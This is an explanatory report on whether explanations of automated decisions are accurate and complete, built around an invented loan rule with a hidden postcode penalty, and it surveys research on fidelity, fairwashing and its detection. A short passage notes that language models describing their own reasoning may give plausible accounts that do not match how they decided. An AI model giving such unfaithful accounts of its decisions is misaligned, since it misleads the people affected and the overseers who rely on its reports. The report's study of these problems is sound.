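# Faithful explanation of automated decisions: accuracy, completeness and manipulation by omission

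## What explanations of automated decisions are for, and whom they serve

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system reaches without meaningful human involvement. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and online shops use them to choose what each visitor sees. An explanation of an automated decision describes how or why the system reached it, and people tend to want one when the decision goes against them. Legislators, regulators and engineers commonly regard explanations as a protection for those people. In doing so, they assume that the explanation is true and omits nothing the person needed to know.

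Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* offers a usable definition of automated decisions. It covers decisions in which "there is no meaningful human involvement" and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person concerned. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, points out in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that a system can fall under these rules without any AI or complex algorithm. Its examples include a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency, and an insurer that uses drivers' social media posts to class them as safe or unsafe and sets their premiums accordingly.

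In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €825 million over its automated decisions about drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the authority examined the years 2018 to 2022 and found that Uber had neither informed drivers properly nor provided adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

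Uber was the deployer in that case, the organisation that uses an automated system on other people and usually controls what those people learn about it. The term comes from Adrian Weller's workshop paper *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), which distinguishes the deployer from the developer, who builds the system. In Weller's example, hired developers build a system that recommends products, Amazon deploys it, and members of the public use it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, use the term "explanation recipient", which can mean the person the decision is about or an outside examiner acting on her behalf. "Recipient" is a better word than "user", which fits a shopper but not a driver who loses an account or an applicant who is refused a loan, because neither of them is using the system.

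### A loan rule and an applicant

An invented lender uses the following rule.

Score = 2 points per €10,000 of annual income + 1 point per year in the current job − 4 points if the applicant's postcode is on the lender's list

The lender approves applicants who score at least 10 and gives proportional points for part of €10,000 in income. Alice earns €40,000, has been in her job for three years and lives in a listed postcode. She gets 8 points for income and 3 for her time in the job, and loses 4 for the postcode. Her total is 7, so the lender refuses her.

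Any one of three changes would have been enough. With €15,000 more income, she would have had 11 + 3 − 4 = 10 points. With three more years in the job, she would have had 8 + 6 − 4 = 10. With the same income and job but an unlisted postcode, she would have had 8 + 3 = 11. Real scoring systems are much more complicated, but here the whole rule is visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

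### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest way to explain the lender's system is to show the points rule itself, which is short enough to read and to apply to any applicant by hand. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls such models self-interpretable and gives decision trees and regression models as common examples.

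Many systems are too complex to read in this way, so their deployers rely on what researchers call post-hoc explanations, which other software produces afterwards. One option is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. Suppose the lender really used a machine learning system with several hundred inputs. The lender could fit a points rule like Alice's to that system's past outputs and offer the rule as the explanation. The rule and the system would agree on many applicants and presumably disagree on some.

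A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. For Alice, counting from zero, the scores are +8 for income, +3 for years in the job and −4 for the postcode. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, such as "with €15,000 more income you would have qualified". Both statements about Alice are true, but the attribution shows the postcode as the only input that counted against her, while the counterfactual makes her income look like the problem.

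Last, a lender can list the principal reasons for refusing credit, as US law requires. A typical list would read "Insufficient income; short time in current job", with no scores or thresholds.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, such as Alice's counterfactual, accounts for one decision. A global explanation, such as the points rule, accounts for how the system works as a whole. Anyone who has the rule can work out the local explanation for any applicant by putting in the figures. But Alice could not reconstruct the rule from the sentence about €15,000, and would not learn from it that a list of postcodes exists.

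### Eight purposes

Weller's workshop paper lists eight purposes that transparency about an algorithmic system can serve. He kept all eight when he expanded the paper into a book chapter, *Transparency* (2017, in print 2019).

1. A developer learns how the system is working, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user gets a sense of what the system does and why, so as to predict what it might do in unforeseen circumstances and to build trust in it.
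3. Society at large becomes comfortable with the system's strengths and limitations and overcomes a reasonable fear of the unknown.
4. A user learns why the system reached one particular decision, checks that it worked properly and can mount a meaningful challenge, for instance over credit or a criminal sentence.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, audits a decision in detail, particularly after something has gone wrong, such as a crash by a self-driving car.
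6. Testers monitor the system against safety standards.
7. A user feels comfortable with a decision and so keeps using the system.
8. A user does something the deployer wants, such as clicking on a recommended product and buying it.

Each purpose may call for a different sort of explanation. Developers learn a lot from seeing which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Weller cites a system that reliably told wolves from huskies in tests but may have been relying on snow in the background. That kind of diagnosis is useful to Alice only if it bears on her own case. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, likewise argues that a developer, a domain expert and an affected person ask different questions of the same system, and that neither a readable model nor a plausible post-hoc account necessarily gives the recipient what she needs.

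In practice, explanations have mostly served developers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Among those who had deployed explanations, feature attribution was the most common technique, and none reported deploying global explanations. The explanations went mostly to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models before release. None of the eight deployments tabulated in the study had the affected person as its audience. For instance, the explanations for a model that predicted loan repayment went to loan officers.

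Some of the obstacles were technical. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked exposing private data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation, and one researcher described explainability as something that higher-ups had marketed. These interviews are at least seven years old, and most of the organisations with deployed explanations belonged to a single industry partnership, so the proportions may well have changed. The findings are still a reason not to assume that an organisation with explanation software is using it to inform the people it makes decisions about.

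### Audience and beneficiary

Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation, the person who receives it, from the beneficiary, whoever gains from it. When Alice learns why the lender refused her and uses the information to correct a mistake, she is both. When a shop tells a customer "recommended because you bought a tent" so that he will buy a sleeping bag, the customer is the audience and, on Weller's account, the shop is the beneficiary. Weller names the deployer as beneficiary for two of the eight purposes, keeping users comfortable and leading them to act. When the audience and beneficiary differ in this way, he regards the motive as suspect and warns of manipulation. He also worries, based on a well-known experiment at a library photocopier, that a deployer might soothe people with a reason that contains no information.

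The socially useful purposes and the deployer's purposes are less distinct than the numbered list suggests. Building a user's trust counts as socially useful and making a user comfortable counts as serving the deployer, but the same sentence can do both. The difference must be whether the system deserves the trust. The customer may also be glad to have the sleeping bag. It is therefore safer to treat the eight purposes as things people want from explanations, possibly several at once, than as eight kinds of explanation.

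The terms "audience" and "beneficiary" can leave someone out entirely. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes a hospital system that warns a clinician about a high-risk patient. Designers naturally write the explanation for the clinician, who has to act on it quickly, but this risks shutting out the patient, who is not the audience and cannot check whether she is the beneficiary. The loan officers in the interview study are in the clinician's position, and their borrowers are in the patient's.

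For the other six purposes, from debugging to safety monitoring, Weller holds that explanations are broadly beneficial for society, provided they are faithful, meaning that they "accurately convey a true understanding without hiding important details". He likens this to the courtroom instruction to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The definition requires both accuracy and completeness, and an explanation can have either without the other. Weller admits that faithfulness is hard to define, calls practical tests for it an open problem, and suggests working on one context at a time. Phillips and colleagues nevertheless quote his definition in full beside their own principle of explanation accuracy, which requires that an explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

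### Why the benefit depends on faithfulness

Weller states his condition in a sentence and does not spell out the reasoning. It can be set out in four steps.

1. Explanations of automated decisions do good because people use them to predict what a system will do, to check that it worked properly, to challenge its decisions and to audit it.
2. False details, or the absence of important ones, defeat those uses.
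3. The deployer usually chooses which details the recipient gets, and may gain from giving false or incomplete ones.
4. So the benefit of an explanation depends on its being faithful, and nobody can take for granted that it is.

The first two steps would hold even if every deployer were honest, since an innocent mistake spoils a check as thoroughly as a lie does. The deployer's control adds a reason to expect misleading explanations. Bordt and colleagues develop this point by distinguishing cooperative from adversarial contexts. A company that builds software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want explanations that help. A bank and an applicant it has refused have conflicting interests. The bank can foresee that she may use the explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory, so it has an incentive to make the decision incontestable and little incentive to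 reveal how the system works. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods give the bank plenty of room to choose an explanation that suits it without anyone noticing.

They conclude that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial contexts. This is a much stronger position than Weller's, and it rests on incentives and on what the techniques permit, not on evidence of how often lenders distort explanations. A lender also has some interest in telling a promising applicant how to qualify next time. The four-step argument needs only the weaker claim that the deployer controls the contents of an explanation and sometimes gains from distorting them.

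The second step is the most open to objection, because whether an omission is "important" can depend on what the explanation is used for. Someone who only wants to know how much more she must earn needs much less information than someone preparing a complaint.

The argument also makes faithfulness necessary for benefit, but not sufficient. Weller himself describes a road network in which six drivers receive accurate information about a road they had not known about. Each then picks the quickest route for himself, and every driver's delay rises from 83 to 92 units of time. Weller also gives other reasons for withholding information, including privacy and the risk that people will game the rules.

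Weller concedes in the same paper that even a faithful explanation may be one the deployer chose from a large set of faithful explanations because it served the deployer's goals. He is discussing explanations meant to prompt a purchase, but the point applies more widely. This concession is more awkward for his definition. If a faithful explanation hides nothing important, two faithful explanations of the same decision should differ only in unimportant ways, and the deployer's choice between them should hardly matter. If the choice does matter, either an explanation can include everything important and still steer people by what it puts first, or an explanation can pass as faithful while hiding something important.

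### Three answers to Alice

If Alice asks the lender why it turned her down, it could reply, "Your income was too low. With €15,000 more you would have qualified." This is true, and Alice will get her loan if she can find better-paid work. But the answer omits the penalty on her neighbourhood, so it serves her badly for other purposes. She would predict a refusal for a colleague with the same salary and the same three years in the job who lives in an unlisted postcode, yet he scores 11 and gets the loan. If the lender has recorded her old address by mistake, she has no reason to check it. She might also have objected to the penalty, but she does not know it exists, so the lender does not have to defend it.

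The lender could instead reply, "We looked at your income and your time in the job. Where you live played no part." This answer mentions more of the rule than the first but is worse, because it contains a falsehood on the point that Alice is most likely to want to contest. The first answer left her ignorant about the postcode, while this one gives her a false belief about it and a reason to stop asking. Disclosing the points would expose the lie, since income and time in the job give her 8 + 3 = 11, which is a pass.

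A third reply gives the full calculation: "You scored 7 and needed 10. You received 8 points for income and 3 for your time in the job, and lost 4 because your postcode is on our list." Now Alice can check each figure, predict her colleague's result correctly, see all three ways of qualifying and challenge the use of postcodes. She still does not know who drew up the list or on what evidence. Weller observes that it can be critical to know how the data behind a system was gathered, who made those choices and what their motives were. Alice can plan her next application without that information, but she will need it if she believes that the list discriminates against people in her neighbourhood.

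## Accuracy: when an explanation is true of the system

An explanation is accurate if everything stated or implied in it about the system is true. The lender's second reply to Alice, that where she lives played no part in the decision, is false but easy to believe. People expect lenders to look at income and employment, and a list of postcodes would surprise many of them. Researchers have often failed to distinguish an explanation's accuracy from how convincing it sounds.

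### Accuracy and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their "faithful" corresponds to "accurate" in this report. It covers only half of Weller's definition, because it does not rule out explanations that hide something important.

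An explanation can be plausible or accurate without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, writes one for each decision. The component learns to produce what a person would say, and nothing guarantees that its text matches how the decision was made. Language models that describe their own reasoning raise a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but inaccurate explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

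Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the recipient. Herman uses "persuasive" broadly, to include ordinary simplification such as cutting a decision tree from forty levels of questions to ten so that someone can read it.

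Herman proposes that developers first produce the most accurate explanation they can and measure how well it matches the model, and only then adapt it to the audience. For Alice, the first step would produce the lender's full calculation, and the second might produce "insufficient income". Anyone who compared the two would see that the second omits the postcode.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes a stricter view. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. This seems right for a lender, which benefits when applicants find its reasons convincing, whether or not they are true. But an accurate explanation that nobody can follow is also of little use to Alice, so some adaptation to the audience is unavoidable.

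### Why asking people does not test accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against checking an explanation by asking people whether it looks right, because their answers measure its plausibility rather than its accuracy. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against "correct" ones that people have written, because those record how a person would have decided. A model may decide differently, and its mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

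Herman adds that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, explanations that share the error will score higher on a test based on human approval. The effect could grow over time, since journals tend to publish the methods that score best and other researchers copy them.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being true of the system, so measuring how well people perform with it does not test its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, reject the odd ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

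In *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image classifiers on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Those explanations may have been accurate, since an explanation can correctly describe how a model went wrong, but a convincing explanation was weak evidence of a correct prediction. Researchers nonetheless often rely on impressions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, a third of which evaluated their explanations anecdotally.

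People can still take part in a proper test if nobody asks for their opinion of the explanation. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, a participant sees the inputs and the explanation but not the decision, and tries to predict it. The experimenter compares the prediction with what the system did. The lender's second reply, if it came with the points, would fail this test because a participant would predict an approval.

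### Fidelity and the missing postcode

When the explanation is a surrogate model, a computer can make the same comparison over many cases. The result is called fidelity.

Fidelity = number of cases in which the surrogate and the system give the same output ÷ number of cases compared

Suppose the lender publishes a surrogate that leaves out the postcode.

Surrogate score = 2 points per €10,000 of annual income + 1 point per year in the current job

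As before, 10 points are enough for approval. An analyst tries the surrogate on 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 live in listed postcodes.

| Applicants | Number | Lender's rule | Surrogate | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted postcode | 900 | Approves or refuses | Same as the rule | Yes |
| Listed postcode, under 10 points before the penalty | 45 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Listed postcode, 10 to under 14 points before the penalty | 40 | Refuses | Approves | No |
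| Listed postcode, 14 or more points before the penalty | 15 | Approves | Approves | Yes |

The surrogate matches the lender's rule for 960 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%, but among applicants from listed postcodes it is only 60%. The 40 mismatches, including Alice, are the applicants who had enough points from income and time in the job but lost the loan because of the postcode penalty. A surrogate can therefore be wrong about everyone whose postcode decided the outcome and still have high overall fidelity.

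The surrogate's average fidelity is high because few applicants come from listed postcodes. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants did and the surrogate were wrong about all 10, its fidelity would rise to 99%.

Some of the matches are also misleading. An applicant from a listed postcode who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 6 + 2 = 8 points under the surrogate and 4 under the lender's rule. Both scores are too low for a loan, so the analyst records a match. But according to the surrogate, she would get the loan if she earned €10,000 more, when in fact the lender would still refuse her because she would have only 8 + 2 − 4 = 6 points.

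Even perfect fidelity would not prove that the explanation was accurate. Suppose that the 100 applicants from listed postcodes all bank at the same local branch, and no other applicant does. A surrogate that deducted 4 points for using that branch would match all 1,000 decisions and still give a false reason. If Alice moved her account and applied again, the move would have no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity to judge accuracy assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that fails in this example.

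COMPAS is a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS scores. Its model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can match the predictions of one that uses only age and criminal history. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. An inaccurate explanation can evidently make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

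### Tests of accuracy

To find out which inputs a system uses, a tester has to change something and check whether the decision changes. One approach is to remove inputs named in the explanation. If the explanation is accurate, removing the inputs it lists as important should change the decision, and removing those it lists as unimportant should not. The lender's claim that Alice's postcode played no part fails this test, because she gets the loan when the postcode penalty is removed.

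Removing one input at a time to test whether it matters works less well when inputs interact. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who lives in a listed postcode or has missed a payment, and both are true of an applicant. Removing either fact alone changes nothing, since the other is enough for a refusal, so the tester would conclude that neither matters. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) formulates a stricter test, in which the decision must stay the same whichever combination of supposedly irrelevant inputs the tester removes. Removing both facts at once would expose the error.

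It is also unclear what removing an input means. A credit model needs a figure for income, and setting that figure to zero creates an applicant unlike any the lender has seen. The test then shows how the system treats artificial cases, which may differ from how it treats real applicants.

Another approach is to replace everything the model has learned with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanations hardly change, they cannot have depended on what the model had learned. Rudin describes a related fault in heat maps that show which parts of an image a classifier uses. The maps can be almost identical for two different answers, so nearly the same map is used to explain why an animal might be a Siberian husky and why it might be a transverse flute. A method can pass the randomisation test and still be inaccurate, because an explanation can respond to a change in the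 model without describing the model correctly.

The most direct way to test an explanation's accuracy is to build a model that follows a chosen rule and check whether the explanation describes that rule. The tester then knows the right answer in advance, which she never does for a deployed system. But chosen rules are usually much simpler than anything a real system has learned, so a method that explains them accurately may not work on real systems.

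### How common methods perform

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used feature attribution methods. LIME makes small changes to one person's details, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple points rule to the results. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs, based on how much each one changes the output when added to different combinations of the others.

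SHAP and LIME can contradict each other. Rawal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict diabetes and applied four attribution methods to a single positive prediction. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis, while according to LIME it counted in favour. A third method ranked a measure of family history as the most important input, although glucose was prominent in the other three. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods define "contribution" differently, so more than one answer may be defensible, but a patient who received only one would not know that.

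Rawal and colleagues also used planted rules to check whether tests of accuracy could tell a true explanation from a false one. They used three datasets, one on credit and two on criminal justice, and models they knew decided by sex or race. Researchers had altered these models so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless input instead. In ten comparisons, a test that varied the supposedly important input was wrong three times, and one that varied the supposedly unimportant inputs was wrong seven times.

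Their own test, AXE, made no mistakes. AXE takes the inputs that an explanation names as most important and finds the past cases most similar to the present one on those inputs alone. It then checks whether the system's outputs in those cases predict its output in this one. True explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and false ones scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

This is a good result on a narrow problem, since each model relied on a single protected characteristic and the experiment covered one family of deliberate manipulations. AXE also measures how well an input predicts the output, which can differ from whether the system uses it. In the bank branch example, postcode and branch predict the lender's decisions equally well, so AXE would give both the same score.

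There is still no agreed test of accuracy for more complicated systems. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions. The results of these measures can vary across tasks and models, and the thesis calls accuracy an open validation problem.

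### Fairwashing

The altered models in that experiment are a case of fairwashing, a term that goes back to *Fairwashing* (2019). *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the risk that someone manipulates a post-hoc explanation so that a fairer model appears to explain an unfair one. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that this is possible with surrogate models and with feature attributions. Some surrogates keep high fidelity while looking fairer than the system they imitate. These experiments do not establish how often deployers do it.

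Aïvodji and colleagues found that a manipulated surrogate could also be used to rationalise later decisions about people outside the group it was built for, and that the manipulation could carry over from one model to another. They conclude that such manipulation will be difficult to detect in practice.

A single recipient has the most difficulty checking whether an explanation is accurate. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her to someone whom a bouncer turns away from a nightclub. The bouncer is discriminating by skin colour but gives another reason that she is likely to accept. She can check that the reason applies to her and fits the refusal, but she cannot check whether he applies the same rule to everyone else, because she has seen only one decision. They prove that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote computer system can likewise never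 rule out a lie.

For instance, the lender could tell Alice, "You need 12 points from income and time in the job, and you have 11." Her score of 11 is correct and the reason fits the refusal, but the threshold of 12 is false. She could discover this only by finding someone with 10 or 11 points who got a loan.

Le Merrer and Trédan also show that false explanations of this kind must produce a contradiction somewhere, which an observer could in principle find by asking for enough explanations. But when they simulated such a search on credit data, the chance of success was low. Anti-discrimination groups use a more practical method to test nightclubs. They send several people who differ only in the characteristic at issue and compare what happens to them. This works because it tests the bouncer's decisions and ignores the reasons given for them.

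An auditor who has information the deployer does not control can do more than Alice can. She can, for example, compare a surrogate's fidelity between groups. The lender's surrogate would certainly attract attention, because its fidelity is 100% in unlisted postcodes and 60% in listed ones. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some gap is inevitable whenever a surrogate is imperfect, and that fairwashing cannot in general be eliminated completely. An honest analyst who wanted a shorter rule might have dropped the postcode because doing so lowers fidelity by only four points, and this would have produced the same gap and the same harm to Alice.

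*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its model of an audit, that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing without an external reference. A company that supplies every answer the auditor receives can make those answers consistent with each other. The paper proposes using a second, trusted source of data, which may be imperfect, though the chance of detection depends on its quality. For the lender, this source could be a set of decisions reported by applicants.

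In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further, arguing that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning treats groups fairly. They reason that such fairness depends on what the model would do if a person's protected characteristic were different, which past observations do not reveal without assumptions about causes.

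These conclusions are compatible with AXE's perfect score. Rawal and colleagues had model predictions they had every reason to trust, and they were ranking explanations they had written themselves. An auditor who has to get the predictions from the deployer is in a much weaker position. But if she can run the real system herself, she can change one applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes. Access to the system therefore matters at least as much as the choice of detection method.

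### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation matching everything the original model computes would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. If both are needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the system in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a recipient cannot tell which group her case falls into. Rudin concludes that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points.

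The argument is strong against surrogates that claim to represent a whole system, but it does not apply to every statement about a system. "With €15,000 more income you would have qualified" is true of Alice, though it does not come close to reproducing the lender's rule. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* recommends treating a surrogate as a tool for deriving explanatory statements, and notes that a local surrogate is accurate only for a "slice" of the model. The lender's surrogate is perfectly accurate about applicants from unlisted postcodes. The lender could truthfully say so, but it would have to disclose that it keeps a list.

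Rudin's recommendation also depends on readable models predicting well enough. She argues that for data with meaningful columns, such as income or age, they often predict about as well as complex ones. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared differed by at most 1% in performance. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. She adds that data entry errors are easy to miss in such a long form, and that with an error rate of 1% per item, more than half of all forms would contain at least one error.

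This evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, and it is strongest for the kind of data lenders and courts hold. For tasks like recognising images or translating text, many developers believe complex models have a large advantage, and Rudin's proposal would sacrifice more accuracy there. She also acknowledges a commercial obstacle, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if anyone could do the calculation by hand.

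A readable model also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that researchers had treated as showing directly what a model relied on until later work cast doubt on this. Rudin's position holds in a given case only if a readable model does the job well enough and the published model, such as a lender's simple points rule, is the one making the decisions.

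### Can a false model give real understanding?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods against critics such as Rudin. He sets out their objection in three premises.

1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It is imperfectly accurate about the original, and sometimes gives a different output.
3. A model with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

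Fleisher accepts the first two premises but denies the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference, and ignoring it makes the relation between pressure, volume and temperature easier to see. Scientists call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's simple rules are idealisations of a complex system. They are easy to understand, they mark some inputs as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and they direct attention to the patterns people care about.

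Some distortions are harmful. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. Farms therefore received a disproportionate share of the blame, and the modellers later removed the distortion. Sullivan adopts an account of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all risk failing by that standard.

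By her standard, leaving the penalty out of the lender's surrogate is a legitimate idealisation for the 900 applicants in unlisted postcodes, because their penalty is zero. But for the 40 whom the lender refused because of their postcode, the surrogate distorts the factor that made the difference.

Fleisher's own standard is looser. He allows a model to set aside real causes to bring out a pattern of interest. Biologists do this when they use a model that assumes an infinite population to explain why vampire bats share food. The surrogate could likewise help a researcher study how the lender weighs income against time in the job. But Fleisher does not think this is enough for the person whose application failed. He writes that if a lender says her income was too low, that had better be what drove the decision.

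Idealisation also assumes an audience that recognises it. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, but Alice would take a score of zero for her postcode as a statement of fact. Fleisher's reply to Rudin therefore answers the claim that post-hoc explanations can never give understanding. Justifying a particular explanation to a particular applicant also requires that it not distort whatever decided her case, and that she know it is a simplification. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree and are open to attack, so successful uses may be rare for now.

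### How much accuracy is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly accurate explanation of a complex model will probably never exist, because any simplification loses information. They see little point in showing this for one method after another, and argue that researchers should instead work out when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. The answer could differ between tasks, regions of the data or individual decisions.

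Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, reach a similar view from philosophy. They hold that a reason can serve as an explanation without being true, as long as it approximates the truth. Successive models of the atom were all wrong in some respect but still allowed physicists to explain more. The story that thunder is Thor hitting an anvil is a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. Besold and Uckelman deliberately leave open how much truth an explanation needs.

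For automated decisions, that question matters most, and no single percentage can answer it. A fidelity of 96% might be enough for an engineer who wants a rough picture of the lender's system, but it doesn't help Alice, because the surrogate is wrong about her. To argue that an explanation is accurate enough, one needs a threshold that suits the recipient's purpose and a way to measure accuracy for people in Alice's position, not for applicants on average.

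A lender could do much of this measuring with little effort. Before sending out a reason based on the surrogate, it could compare the surrogate's output with the actual decision. In Alice's case the surrogate outputs "approve" but the lender refused, so any reason drawn from it is unsafe. The lender could also run any suggested change through the real system, which would expose the false promise that €10,000 more income is enough and the useless advice to change bank branches. Alice cannot make either check without access to the system.

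## Completeness: which details may be left out

A lender that checked every statement in an explanation against its own system could still hide the postcode penalty from Alice by leaving it out. Weller's definition of a faithful explanation rules out such omissions by requiring that nothing important be hidden. One objection is that every explanation leaves out almost everything.

### Why no explanation includes everything

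Lewis argues in his 1986 philosophical essay *Causal Explanation* that every event has a long and complicated causal history, and that to explain an event is to give some information about that history. A lender could not report the whole history of Alice's refusal, which includes her application, the programmer who typed the number 4, whoever put her postcode on the list, her own decision to live there and the invention of postcodes.

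Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, compares real explanations with an imaginary "ideal explanatory text" containing everything relevant to why an event happened. Nobody could write one in practice. Railton counts a statement as explanatory if it reduces someone's uncertainty about what that text would say. "Your income was too low" does this for Alice's refusal, and so would many other statements about it.

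People expect an explanation to give only a few causes. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the research, drawing on a 2019 review by Tim Miller. A few dozen events may lead up to a fatal car crash, but people who explain the crash pick out one or two. They favour unusual causes, so they are more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than a speed of 75 miles an hour on a highway. They also favour deliberate acts, things somebody could have changed, and whatever they consider most relevant.

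These habits work less well when the two sides have different ideas of what is unusual. The lender's staff see the postcode penalty every day and might not think to mention it, but it would astonish Alice. The standard also can't be whatever satisfies the person who asked, because Alice might be satisfied with "your income was too low" and still have missed what decided her case. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's complaint that a purely pragmatic account of explanation has no place for objective relevance.

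Completeness has to mean including every important detail, and someone has to decide which details those are. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European regulation think tank, notes that making information understandable means omitting some of it, and that some of the omitted information may be important to at least some users. CERRE says this has already left organisations unsure how much EU data protection law requires them to disclose.

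### A test of importance

A detail is important if adding it would change what the recipient may reasonably conclude or do, given her purpose. The lender's first reply to Alice, "Your income was too low. With €15,000 more you would have qualified," left out an important detail, the postcode penalty. Knowing about it would change what she should predict about her colleague and give her a reason to check her recorded address. The name of the programming language is unimportant because it would not affect what she may reasonably conclude or do.

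The word "reasonably" excludes reactions that the detail does not support. If Alice is superstitious and would abandon her plans on learning that the lender scored her on Friday the 13th, the date is still unimportant. A detail can also be important even if she would need help to see why it matters.

Some details matter only in combination. "You scored 7" means little to Alice by itself, and so does "applicants need 10 points". Together they show that she was three points short. A lender that tested each sentence separately could wrongly conclude that it was safe to omit both.

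The lender also does not know what Alice wants to do or whether she has moved house. It can ask her, or it can cover the purposes that refused applicants commonly have, such as reapplying, challenging the refusal and checking for discrimination.

### The same omission, three purposes

If Alice owns her flat, will not move and only wants to reapply, leaving out the postcode penalty does her no harm. She needs €15,000 more income or three more years in her job, whether or not she knows why she lost 4 points. If she rents and could easily move, the same omission hides what may be her easiest option, since moving to an address outside the listed postcodes would bring her to 8 + 3 = 11 points.

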